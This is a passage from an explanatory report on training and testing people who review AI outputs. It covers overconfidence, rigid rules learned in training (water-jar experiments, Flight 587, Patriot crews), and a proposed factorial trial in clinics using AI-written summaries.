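If individuals follow this curve as they learn, a short introductory course could make a wary beginner too trusting. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not randomly assign their knowledge. Enthusiasts, for instance, may both read more about AI and trust it more. A trainer could look for the curve by testing the same people before, during and after a longer course. If over-reliance rose at first and then fell, that would be a reason not to send people back to work after the first lesson.

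Fernandes and colleagues found more overconfidence at higher levels of AI literacy, while Horowitz and Kahn found that over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable people. Both could be right, since the first study measured what people thought of their own scores and the second measured how they used advice. An expert might overrate her work with AI and still know when to question a recommendation.

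### Holding a certificate

A certificate usually shows that someone attended a course or passed a test, but its holder may take it as proof that she can catch errors at work. To check for this, a trainer can give everyone the same test and tell them their scores, then ask a random half to predict their future catch rate before they receive their certificates and the other half afterwards. Everyone needs to see their scores before predicting, because learning that they passed could be a good reason for more confidence. If the second half still predict a higher rate, the certificate has raised their confidence without adding any skill.

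Employers can make the same mistake. In the earlier example, the average reviewer caught 10 of 20 errors before the course. Suppose a colleague checked every summary she accepted and caught half of the remaining errors, bringing the total to 15. After the course she catches 12 on her own, but the clinic stops the second check because she has a certificate. The total falls from 15 to 12, even though she has improved. The warning sign in the records would be that the employer checks certified staff less than before, without test results good enough to justify the change.

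A certificate is especially weak evidence if it depends on how competent people say they feel. In the French school workshop, Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own AI and thinking skills did not predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they did on the science problems. An employer may learn even less from a certificate of attendance. None of the experiments described here measured the effect of receiving a certificate.

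### AI can raise confidence without any training

An evaluator might blame a course for overconfidence that comes from using the AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, none of whom received training. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The experimenters chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong.

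Only the third experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence. Some participants could consult the AI, and some earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | No AI | AI available | No AI, with payment | AI available, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answers correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

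Without payment, people working alone were, on average, about as confident as they were accurate, while those with access to the AI were about 66 points more confident than accurate. The comparison is rough because people rated how confident they were, not the probability that they were right, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the wording of the question.

Some of that confidence may have been reasonable given what participants knew. People whose AI is normally right have reason to trust it on a question about films, and participants weren't told that these questions were chosen to make it fail. The fall in accuracy still matters, because some people who would have answered correctly alone must have accepted a wrong suggestion.

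The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, and combines this with confidence figures from the third experiment. The fall comes from a different experiment, which did not measure confidence, so the two results are not changes in the same group of people.

Both trained and untrained people need to use the AI when the course is evaluated. If the clinic measured confidence without AI before the course and with AI afterwards, it could find a large increase that had nothing to do with the training. The test should also let reviewers say they can't tell and pass the case to someone else. Otherwise, it won't detect people who have stopped admitting uncertainty.

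### Evidence against a general rule

Training doesn't always make people overconfident. Clerc and colleagues' workshop changed how pupils used the chatbot but barely changed how they rated themselves, and no single self-rating changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. But those ratings were poor guides to behaviour, so they can't rule out overconfidence about catching errors.

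*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The academy group had better-calibrated views of AI and was less susceptible to automation bias. The study attributes some protection to military training in decision-making and AI. But the academy selects its students, and they differ from the public in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what the training contributed. The results also suggest that reducing automation bias doesn't necessarily reduce unwarranted aversion to AI, which is another reason to count needless overrides.

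Some confidence may also help people supervise. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating its output. Trying to lower everyone's confidence could discourage the people most willing to check.

### Trying to correct overconfidence

An obvious way to correct overconfidence is to have trainees write down how many errors they expect to catch, take a scored test and compare the numbers. This makes the gap visible, but asking for a careful estimate may not remove it. Fernandes and colleagues offered participants extra money for judging their own performance accurately, and the participants still overestimated it. They gave their estimates after working on the problems, so the experiment didn't test whether predicting beforehand and then getting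 feedback reduces overconfidence. None of the other experiments described here tested that for catching AI errors either.

Feedback has better support, though mostly for related skills. As an earlier section described, it can improve people's calibration about their own answers and make them less swayed by a confident AI. Feedback on error detection should show trainees which errors they missed, how confident they had been, what evidence would have exposed each error, and which correct outputs they rejected. In *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers' productivity*, Somers reports that Dell'Acqua and his co-author Kellogg recommend giving workers performance feedback while they learn where AI works well. Their experiment with the consultants did not test this advice.

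Marcoccia and colleagues tested rewards for accuracy. In the third experiment, payment raised accuracy among people with AI from 10% to 17%, and they consulted the AI slightly less often, but their confidence did not fall significantly. In the fourth experiment, with a reminder of the payment before each question, the share of questions AI users declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among paid participants without AI. Small rewards apparently helped people use the AI more carefully without restoring their willingness to admit ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how language models fail would work better.

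Another possible remedy is to finish a course with hard cases, so that trainees don't leave after an unbroken run of successes. The Berlin experiments offer some indirect support, since students who had experienced a diagnostic aid's failure were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. But they did not test hard cases at the end of a course or measure whether such cases corrected people's confidence in their overrides. Hard cases could also discourage people who already underestimate themselves, as the tutorial on logic questions may have done.

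Hard cases can also make the measurement misleading. Suppose a reviewer correctly expects to catch 80% of ordinary errors, but the final test contains ten unusually difficult ones and she catches four. Her prediction was about ordinary errors, so this result doesn't show that she overestimated herself. The trainer should describe each kind of case beforehand, ask for a separate prediction for each, and mix in correct outputs that look equally suspicious. A reviewer who predicts 80% for ordinary errors and 40% for difficult ones, and achieves both, knows which cases to pass to someone else.

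## Checking whether training has taught rigid rules

A reviewer can know how good she is and still rely on a rule that has stopped working. Suppose the clinic's trainers notice that the AI model tends to invent details in long summaries, so they teach staff to reject any summary longer than a page. Then a new version of the model starts writing more than a page for nearly every patient. The staff's rule is a *brittle* *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that works on the practised cases but that people keep applying where the reason for it no longer holds.

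Ordinary test results can hide a brittle rule. The table shows a reviewer who overrides 90% of long summaries and 10% of short ones without checking their contents.

| Test material | Wrong summaries that are long | Right summaries that are long | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice set | 80% | 20% | 74% | 26% | about 1.3 |
| Balanced test | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
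| After an update | 20% | 80% | 26% | 74% | about −1.3 |

She looks reasonably skilled on the practice set. The balanced test, in which length doesn't predict errors, shows that she was relying only on length. After an update that reverses the link between length and errors, she does worse than chance.

To check for a brittle rule, a trainer can include cases where the rule gives the wrong answer and score them separately. A low score on those cases doesn't prove the reviewer is rigid, because a rule based on length, for example, is sensible while length predicts errors. The trainer also needs to tell her which answers were right and count how many cases it takes her to drop the rule. If staff who took the course take longer than staff who didn't, the course has probably made them more rigid.

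### How practice can hide a simpler method

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration of this problem in 1942. Participants had to measure out an amount of water using three unmarked jars. For example, jar A might hold 21 units, B 127 and C 3, with a goal of 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Participants solved several problems that all needed this method, B − A − 2C.

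Then they got a problem like this one: A holds 23, B holds 49, C holds 3, and the goal is 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is much easier to fill A and pour off enough to fill C (23 − 3 = 20). People who had practised the long method often missed the short one, while people without that practice usually found it.

In a third kind of problem, the long method fails. If the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 and the goal is 25, the long method gives 42, while the short one gives 28 − 3 = 25.

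Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested whether more practice makes people more rigid. They randomly assigned 81 students to solve between 0 and 40 practice problems that required a long method. All the students then solved two problems that allowed either the long method or a shorter one, one problem on which the long method failed, and two more that allowed either method.

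| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem where the long method fails | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

After 40 practice problems, more than half the students failed a problem that needed only one subtraction. The groups were small (the last column appears to describe 14 people), but the overall decline was statistically significant. Luchins had claimed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Another theory predicts that very long practice makes a method automatic, which frees people to think about whether it fits. Crooks and McNeil found no sign of this with the amounts of practice they tested.

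A trainer who watched only the practice would have seen steady progress. Students who solved one practice problem took 32 seconds on it, while those who solved 40 took 18 seconds on the last one, and nearly all their answers were correct.

The long method gave the right answer to four of the five later problems, and looking for a shortcut takes effort, so sticking with the long method was not always a mistake. It mainly did harm on the one problem where the method failed, and a reviewer of AI outputs may not find out that she has met such a case.

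A warning can help. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), more than half the people Luchins told "Don't be blind" found the simple solution. However, the researchers concluded that most attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had failed, according to a description of the experiment from Psychology Software Tools.

Stress may strengthen the effect. Cowen (1952), in *The Influence of Varying Degrees of Psychological Stress on Problem-Solving Rigidity*, reported that people under stress were more rigid on the jar problems. Later experiments on stress and habits, described above, gave mixed results, so a trainer should test for rigidity under pressure without assuming that pressure always increases it.

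### Flight 587

American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York on 12 November 2001, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The first officer, who was flying the Airbus A300-600, had pushed the rudder pedals back and forth until the tail fin broke off. The rudder, the movable part of the fin, swings the nose left or right. Pilots normally roll an airliner by turning a control wheel that moves surfaces on the wings.

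The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, examined his training as well as the aircraft. According to its report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), American had developed a course on recovering from *upsets*, in which an aircraft tips far out of its normal position. The course met a need, because loss of control was the leading cause of accidents to large airliners between 1987 and 1996 and most airline pilots had no training in upsets.

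The classroom part taught that the rudder becomes the most effective way to roll an aircraft when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. The instructor recommended small, smooth movements and warned that jamming in full rudder was how to start a spin. Pilots also learned that full rudder could be appropriate in some extreme situations. The rule therefore applied only at steep angles and usually called for small movements.

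One simulator exercise went differently:

1. The instructor told the pilot that he was taking off behind a heavy jet and warned him about its *wake turbulence*, the disturbed air that an aircraft leaves behind it.
2. The simulator rolled the aircraft about 10° one way and then past 90° the other way.
3. During the first part of the roll, the simulator ignored the wheel and pedals so that the aircraft would reach a steep bank. Pilots did not know this, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.
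4. The controls began to work again once the bank reached 50° or ten seconds had passed.

Pilots were practising a fast, strong response to wake turbulence without the condition for using it or the limit on it. Because the controls did nothing at first, the pilots could also learn that large control movements had little effect. Real wakes are much milder for aircraft of this size. In the pilot reports that the NTSB reviewed, the estimated bank angle was usually 30° or less and never more than 60°.

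Investigators later gave six pilots the classroom training and had them try the exercise. On the first attempt, all six turned the wheel fully and pressed a rudder pedal. The investigators had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may not have caused this response, but the exercise let pilots rehearse it.

Flight 587 took off behind a Boeing 747 and met its wake twice. The second time, the aircraft was already banked 23° to the left, and the NTSB's simulations suggest the wake would have rolled it only about 10° further. The first officer turned the wheel sharply to the right and pressed the right pedal. The aircraft swung hard to the right, and he pressed the left pedal, then the right again.

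Within about seven seconds, the load on the fin reached roughly twice the maximum expected in service. The first officer may have mistaken the effects of his own pedal movements for more turbulence. If he had stopped moving the pedals at any point before the fin broke, the aircraft would have steadied itself.

The NTSB identified his unnecessary and excessive pedal movements as the source of the load. It named two contributing factors, the design of the rudder system and elements of the training course. The evidence on each is as follows:

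- **The pilot.** A captain who flew with him in 1997 remembered him responding to a wake with rapid, alternating full rudder. When the captain questioned this, he insisted that the course had taught him to do it.
- **The aircraft.** At the speed of the accident, the pedals reached their limit after about 30% of the movement available on the ground. They also needed less force than those of any other airliner the NTSB compared. He could have been using all the available rudder while believing that he was using less than a third of it.
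- **The course.** The simulator exercise exaggerated the danger of wake turbulence and hid how strongly the aircraft responds to the rudder.

Two of the five board members wanted the course listed before the aircraft's design. They argued that investigators had found no unusual rudder use by the pilot before he took the course, and that the rudder system had caused no such problem in some 16 million hours of testing and operation. But the lack of earlier examples from the pilot is weak evidence, because it depends partly on colleagues' memories. Many other American pilots also took the course without overreacting, so the training can't explain the accident by itself.

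The investigation also found that many pilots believed a rigid rule, that no movement of the controls could break an aircraft flying below its *design manoeuvring speed*. Engineers design for only one full movement of one control, after which the aircraft returns to steady flight. An official handbook had left out that condition and described any combination of control movements as safe.

American had received warnings about the course. In 1997, one of its own technical managers wrote that it was "exceptionally dangerous" to teach the rudder as the main way to control roll in certain upsets, and that the simulators did not behave like the aircraft and were very likely to give pilots false confidence. The same year, representatives of the manufacturers and the US aviation regulator called the course excellent but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. The airline added a reminder about gentle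 rudder use to a training video, but the simulator exercise still let pilots practise using the rudder less gently.

### Patriot crews in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them with or without a person's approval. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes three Patriot friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot units misidentified coalition aircraft and fired on them, killing three people.

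Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default and described the time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile as very limited. A British inquiry into the loss of a Tornado jet found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Kahn and colleagues quote criticism that the Army's training emphasised "rote drills" over high-level judgement. Another researcher they quote describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question.

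That rule makes sense if nearly everything the system labels a missile is one. Suppose the system recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes 0.5% of friendly aircraft for missiles. If half the objects it tracks are missiles, a missile label is right 99.5% of the time. If only one object in 1,000 is a missile, the label is right about 17% of the time. The same drill would be reasonable in the first case and disastrous in the second, even though the system's error rates are the same.

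In some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person had to approve the attack and did so despite the wrong identification. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, blamed a series of human and machine failures rather than training or trust alone. It criticised the system's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy. Even a crew that had learned to ask more questions would have needed evidence to answer them within a minute.

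The Navy uses a similar system called Aegis but keeps people more involved. Several trained sailors help identify each object, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction and advised crews to send other aircraft to look. But the manual also had its own rigid rule, which required crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the right identification signal didn't arrive.

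In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes used the Aegis combat system to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack. The crew reported a descending military aircraft when they needed to trust Aegis, which had correctly shown a climbing civilian one.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can build a bias towards or against automation into their practices, and that either bias can end in disaster. Their comparison can't show which approach is safer, because Patriot crews on land and Aegis crews at sea have different threats, staffing and time to decide, and because they don't compare the number of mistakes with the number of decisions. The Navy manual was published three years after the Vincennes incident, so it can't show what that crew had learned.

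### Rules that expire when a model changes

Staff who supervise AI pick up rules from courses, colleagues and experience. The table gives three plausible ones.

| Rule | Why it might work | How an update could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust long answers | The old model adds invented details when it writes at length | The new model writes long answers to everything, or makes its worst mistakes by leaving things out |
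| Look for missing sources | The old model gives no source when it is guessing | The new model cites a real document every time, including documents that don't support the claim |
| Trust stated certainty | The old model is usually right when it says it is sure | The new model sounds sure about everything |

The second rule may be particularly hard to give up because following it feels like checking. A reviewer who sees a source for every claim may stop there, but she has to open each source to find out whether it supports the claim.

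Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but the people working with it less accurate, because users learn where the old version fails and the new version fails in other places. They measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

Suppose an old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. A reviewer has learned to recognise the other 20 and handles them herself, getting 15 right, so the team gets 95 right. An update raises the model's score to 90. It now gets 18 of the 20 difficult cases right but fails on 8 of the 80 that the old model got right, so its compatibility with the old model is 72/80, or 90%. If the reviewer keeps her old rule, she accepts the new model's answers on those 80 cases, of which 72 are right, and still gets 15 of the other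 20 right. The team's score falls from 95 to 87, below the 90 the new model would get alone.

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes prediction tasks. They proposed penalising a new model during training for errors on cases the old one got right, which can reduce overall accuracy somewhat. An organisation that buys its AI from another company usually can't do this, but it can run its practice cases through both versions and show reviewers the ones that only the new version gets wrong.

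Advice about how to use a model can also become outdated. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Someone who had learned in March that this instruction made answers reliable would have been wrong by June. Both versions are long out of date, but users of newer models can run into the same problem.

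Users may not notice an update. Kahn and colleagues describe one that Tesla sent to two million vehicles in December 2023, which added new alerts and controls in response to concerns about drivers misusing its driver-assistance software. Drivers could read a summary of the changes but received no training or test.

### Why simple rules are still useful

A programme that dropped simple rules would lose a lot. A reviewer can apply "check every dose against the record" in seconds, a new employee can learn it in a morning, and a manager can audit it by checking whether the reviewer opened the record. An instruction to use good judgement is much harder to audit. A tired or intimidated reviewer may also find it easier to refuse an output by pointing to a rule.

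In the retraining after Flight 587, American also taught its A300 pilots a simple rule that if their control movements caused unexpected motion, they should return the controls to neutral until the aircraft steadied. This rule covers many more situations than "use the rudder in wake turbulence", because the pilot doesn't need to know what caused the motion.

Rules that trigger a check also tend to fail less badly than rules that trigger a rejection. Suppose 980 of 1,000 summaries are right and, after an update, 80% of the right ones are long. Staff who reject every long summary will needlessly override 784 of them. Staff who check every long summary for two minutes will spend about 26 hours on those 784 but can still accept them, and the wasted time gives the clinic a reason to notice that the rule is out of date. Checking loses this advantage when it takes longer than the decision allows.

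### Making rules less brittle

Trainers can make a rule less brittle by varying the examples so that the obvious feature doesn't always go with the error. For the rule about length, they would need right and wrong summaries of both lengths. In the Delft experiment, varied practice helped pilots land with an unfamiliar combination of faults. But the examples have to include the kinds of error trainees will face, since the Berlin students who practised on missed alarms still accepted wrong diagnoses.

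Another remedy is to teach the reason along with the rule. A reviewer who is taught "Distrust long answers, because this version invents details when it runs out of evidence" knows what to look for and when the rule no longer applies. After the accident, American taught its A300 pilots how the rudder system limits pedal movement and why alternating movements can overload the fin. It also stopped presenting the simulator exercise as a departure behind a heavy jet, and instructors began freezing the simulator during an upset to discuss it before the pilot recovered. The NTSB did not report a test of whether these changes improved pilots' responses.

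Giving reasons for a rule may not be enough if practice contradicts them, so the exercises should include cases where the rule misleads. In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, about 30% of all students used the short method on both of the first two problems. After a problem where the long method failed, 54% used the short method on both of the last two. Every group got the failing problem, so some students might have found the short method anyway. Among students given 40 practice problems, the share rose only from 7% to 29%, so misleading cases should probably be introduced early rather than saved for the end.

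Trainers can also teach people to question their first explanation. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, developed such a course for naval officers who have to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. It has four steps:

1. Build a story that explains what the aircraft is doing and what its crew intends.
2. Look for evidence that conflicts with the story.
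3. Evaluate the story by asking what would have to be true to explain the conflict away. If that takes too many unlikely assumptions, consider another story.
4. Plan for the possibility that the story is wrong.

In one exercise, the instructor claims to have a crystal ball showing that the officer's conclusion is false, and the officer has to explain how it could be false. The course also teaches officers when to skip this kind of questioning and act. Further thought is worthwhile only if there is time for it, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unusual in some way.

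In tests, training led naval officers to identify more conflicting evidence and think of more alternative explanations. In some scenarios, their conclusions also came closer to an expert's. This is encouraging for people who have to judge ambiguous evidence quickly. But someone can produce more explanations without getting better at choosing between them, and the officers were judging aircraft rather than the outputs of an AI system. A test of similar training for AI reviewers would need to measure whether they catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs. It would also need to include cases where a rule from the course gives the wrong answer.

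## Testing a training programme by experiment

Finding out whether such a programme works requires a trial. For example, a group of clinics that all use AI-written summaries could randomly assign its staff to one of three courses, each lasting three hours.

- **Control.** A course on an unrelated part of the job, such as data protection.
- **Instruction.** How the AI writes summaries, where it goes wrong and how to check it, with examples already marked as wrong.
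- **Failure practice.** A half-hour version of the same explanation, then two and a half hours of looking for errors, with feedback.

The control course has to be as long as the others because time away from work, attention from a trainer and the knowledge of being in a study could all change how carefully people check. The Qazi trial had no untrained group. In this design, comparing the instruction and control groups measures the effect of the explanation, and comparing the practice and instruction groups measures the effect of spending most of the time on failures.

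In the test, each person reviews 50 summaries, with two minutes for each. One summary contains a serious error, which matches the 2% error rate at work. Half the people from each course take the test in calm conditions and half under stress. Within each half, some people get a kind of failure that the practice course covered, and others get a kind it left out. The three courses, two conditions and two kinds of failure make 12 groups.

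Statisticians call this a *factorial trial*. An *interaction* occurs when one factor's effect depends on the level of another, such as when training helps less under stress. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, which extends the CONSORT reporting standards for randomised trials to this design, recommends that researchers state whether they expect an interaction and which groups form the main comparisons. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* also recommends that they specify the effect they want to estimate. If practice raises the catch rate by 18 percentage points in calm conditions and 2 under stress, the average of 10 doesn't describe the effect in either condition, so a clinic worried about emergencies should name the effect under stress as its main question.

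### The first failure after good service

A person's response to the first failure matters most because only that failure surprises them. In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, people ran a simulated process-control system with a decision aid that worked perfectly for several trials. The aid then failed without warning, disappearing for one group and giving wrong advice to another. A control group never had an aid.

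While the aid worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, with less effort. When it failed, all three got worse. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed people down. Earlier comparisons of the two had not separated the effect of the kind of error from the effect of how much people expected an error. Wickens and colleagues avoided this by giving each group only one kind of error, as the first failure it experienced.

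*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes two other experiments that measured how people handled an automated system's first failure. In one, people practised for several hours with a simulated robotic arm whose automation was perfect. On the seventh test trial, wrong coordinates steered the arm towards a table, and the collision warning also failed. The more the automation had been doing, the better people performed on normal trials and the worse they coped with the failure. In the other, 48 people with air traffic control experience used a reliable aid until it recommended a manoeuvre into the path of another aircraft. An extra display of the aircraft's heights removed much of the harm, so a clinic might also compare its training course with an improved display.

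The clinics' trial should therefore put its one error at a random place among the last 20 summaries, after everyone has seen at least 30 correct ones. That is still a short run of correct summaries compared with what people would see over months at work. Asking people to pay attention may not offset the effect of surprise. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, instructions meant to increase attention made comparatively little difference when a diagnostic aid first failed.

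The trial also needs a control group that works from the same records without any AI summary. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, counted people as over-reliant whenever they and the AI both got a question wrong. By that measure, tutors who saw only the AI's label were over-reliant 66% of the time. Some would presumably have been wrong without the AI's label. The baseline rate, from a control group that saw no AI suggestions, was significantly lower.

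### Failures that nobody planted

A planted error is a poor stand-in for an out-of-distribution failure because someone had to think of it first, so the clinics need real errors. To find them, they can run the AI silently on past records and have experts check a random sample of its summaries. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error, finding 60 such errors means checking about 3,000 summaries, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. Collecting the errors that staff have reported would take far less work, but it would miss the errors that nobody noticed.

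The experts then sort the failures into families by cause. The AI might confuse two patients with the same name, misread a scanned handwritten note, miss an allergy mentioned only in a letter, or list a medicine that was stopped in a later note. The practice course uses two of these families, and the test for transfer uses the other two. The test needs new families rather than just new examples, because someone who has practised on 20 stopped medicines may recognise the twenty-first. If half the practice group trains on one pair and half on the other, a difference between practised and unpractised failures can't come from one pair being harder.

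Even a held-out family of failures may involve records similar to the AI's training data. To test failures that are strictly out-of-distribution, the clinics have to ask the developer what the training data contained and then find records unlike it, perhaps those of newborns. The test should also include correct summaries of such records, so that nobody can pass by rejecting every summary.

*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of automated advice on avoiding ship collisions, gave wrong advice more often on harder trials because real automation plausibly does the same. Copying this pattern makes a test more realistic, but wrong outputs then tend to fall on hard cases, so the test also needs hard cases where the output is right.

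With natural failures, somebody also has to decide what counts as wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured over-reliance among people labelling medical images with AI help. They were over-reliant on 15.6% of trials when judged by the dataset's original labels, but on 7.8% when judged by an independent radiological standard that covered only the 27 unambiguous images out of 50. Roughly half of the drop came from leaving out the ambiguous images and the rest from changing the labels.

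Among those 27 images, the AI never reported disease in a healthy patient, so the test could only show whether people accepted a missed diagnosis. The clinics should have at least two experts judge each record before seeing the AI's summary, score the disputed cases separately, and check that the final set includes both false statements and omissions.

### Tests that change behaviour

People who know they are looking for an error look harder. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, inserts one known error and compares a neutral request with an explicit request to audit. The clinics could run the same comparison with people by telling most participants only that the study concerns how staff use summaries, and telling a random subset that one summary may be wrong. If the warned group catches 70% of the errors and the others catch 40%, results from announced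 tests are a poor guide to ordinary work. Participants should agree beforehand that the researchers will withhold some details, and the researchers should disclose those details afterwards.

Frequent errors also change the criterion, as in the earlier calculation for practice sets. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. These large drops occurred at an error rate of 30%, which is far from normal, and the averages combine the first, unexpected error with up to eleven later ones.

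*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers, warns that repeating the same few failures may make participants highly practised at them. Participants who have finished can also tell colleagues what to expect. Giving people different errors at different places in the test limits this.

### Checking that the stress was stressful

In the high-stress condition, a senior colleague might watch from the 25th summary onwards, question the reviewer's decisions and say that she will discuss the results with the reviewer's manager. Reviewers in both conditions should get two minutes per summary. If reviewers in the high-stress condition had less time, the trial could not separate the effect of anxiety from the effect of having less time to check.

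Three measurements can show whether people were under stress, and each has a weakness.

- **Heart rate** responds within seconds, so researchers can look at the minutes around the failure. It also rises with movement and mental effort.
- **Cortisol**, a hormone measurable in saliva, typically peaks 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event begins. It varies with the time of day, so both conditions should run at the same hours, with one sample before the stressor and another about 25 minutes after it starts.
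- **Self-report** is cheap and covers what the person felt, but people may report the stress they think the researchers expect.

If none of the three measures differs between the calm and stressful conditions, the trial has not tested performance under stress. Researchers shouldn't respond by excluding participants who stayed calm, because a good course might have calmed them, and excluding them would make it look worse.

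### Testing again

The same people take another test after six weeks of normal work. Reviewing correct summaries every day, or losing the habit of reading records unaided, could weaken what they learned on the course. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. They separate four effects, which the invented scores below illustrate.

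| Effect | Comparison | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of AI, against never using it | 70 and 64 | +6 |
| Habituation | Regular use, against first use | 66 and 70 | −4 |
| Global | Regular use, against never using it | 66 and 64 | +2 |
| Skilling | Regular users with the AI switched off, against people who never used it | 60 and 64 | −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, so reporting it alone would hide the loss of two thirds of the initial benefit. Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects by giving some people the AI at different times, taking it away from others at different times, and keeping one group always on it and another always off it. These are effects of access to AI rather than of training, but the clinics could still use the skilling test by having some trained and untrained staff work without the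 AI after six weeks.

Testing can itself train people, since someone who misses an error in the first test and is told about it gets an extra lesson. A random part of each group should therefore skip the first test and not face an AI failure in a test until six weeks. Each test should also use new records. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases without and then with a language model on the same day, so seeing the cases a second time may explain part of any gain.

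A third test follows a model update, which Wang and Baiocchi's design does not cover because it assumes an unchanging algorithm. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* offers a simple template. Its participants classified vessels with an aid that was 90% accurate for some people and 60% for others. After 40 classifications, the aid became 75% accurate for everyone, without any announcement. In the clinics' version, half the staff move to the new model and half stay with the old one, so that the update's effect can be separated from other changes over time. The test includes summaries that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, because these are the cases in which a rule learned in training is most likely to mislead staff.

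### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Researchers who measure six outcomes and choose their favourite afterwards can usually find one that improved. Publishing the plan beforehand prevents this.

| Outcome | How the clinics would measure it |
|---|---|
| d′ and c | From overrides of wrong and right summaries, estimated for each group, since one failure per person is too few for individual scores |
| Calibration | Stated chance of error for each summary, and a catch rate that each person predicts before the test |
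| Time to override | Share of wrong summaries overridden within 30, 60 and 120 seconds |
| Quality of the action | Marks for the correction from an expert who doesn't know which course the person took |
| Harm from needless overrides | Delays, repeated work and worse treatment, in the same units as the harm from misses |

Overall accuracy is a bad main outcome when errors are rare. Raising the catch rate from 40% to 55% would increase overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice about used cars, mainly measured whether the final decision was correct, but its published plan also split the decisions into accepting right advice, overriding wrong advice, accepting wrong advice and overriding right advice.

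Average time to override can mislead too. Suppose ten quick reviewers catch an error in 60 seconds each, and training enables ten slower reviewers, who would otherwise have missed it, to catch it in 110 seconds. The average rises from 60 to 85 seconds although nobody has slowed down. Counting the overrides made by each deadline avoids this problem.

The plan should also set a limit on needless overrides. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a needless override, raising the catch rate by 15 percentage points catches 3 more errors per 1,000 summaries and prevents as much harm as 57 needless overrides would cause. A rise of 5.8 percentage points in the rate of needless overrides among the 980 correct summaries would cancel that gain. If half the overrides of wrong summaries failed to fix anything, a rise of only 2.9 points would cancel it.

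### Reading four patterns

The figures below are invented. The first row is the control group, and each other row is a possible result for a trained group.

| Result | Practised failures caught | Unpractised failures caught | Right outputs overridden | Catch rate people predict | d′, practised and unpractised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 40% | 40% | 5% | 50% | 1.4, 1.4 |
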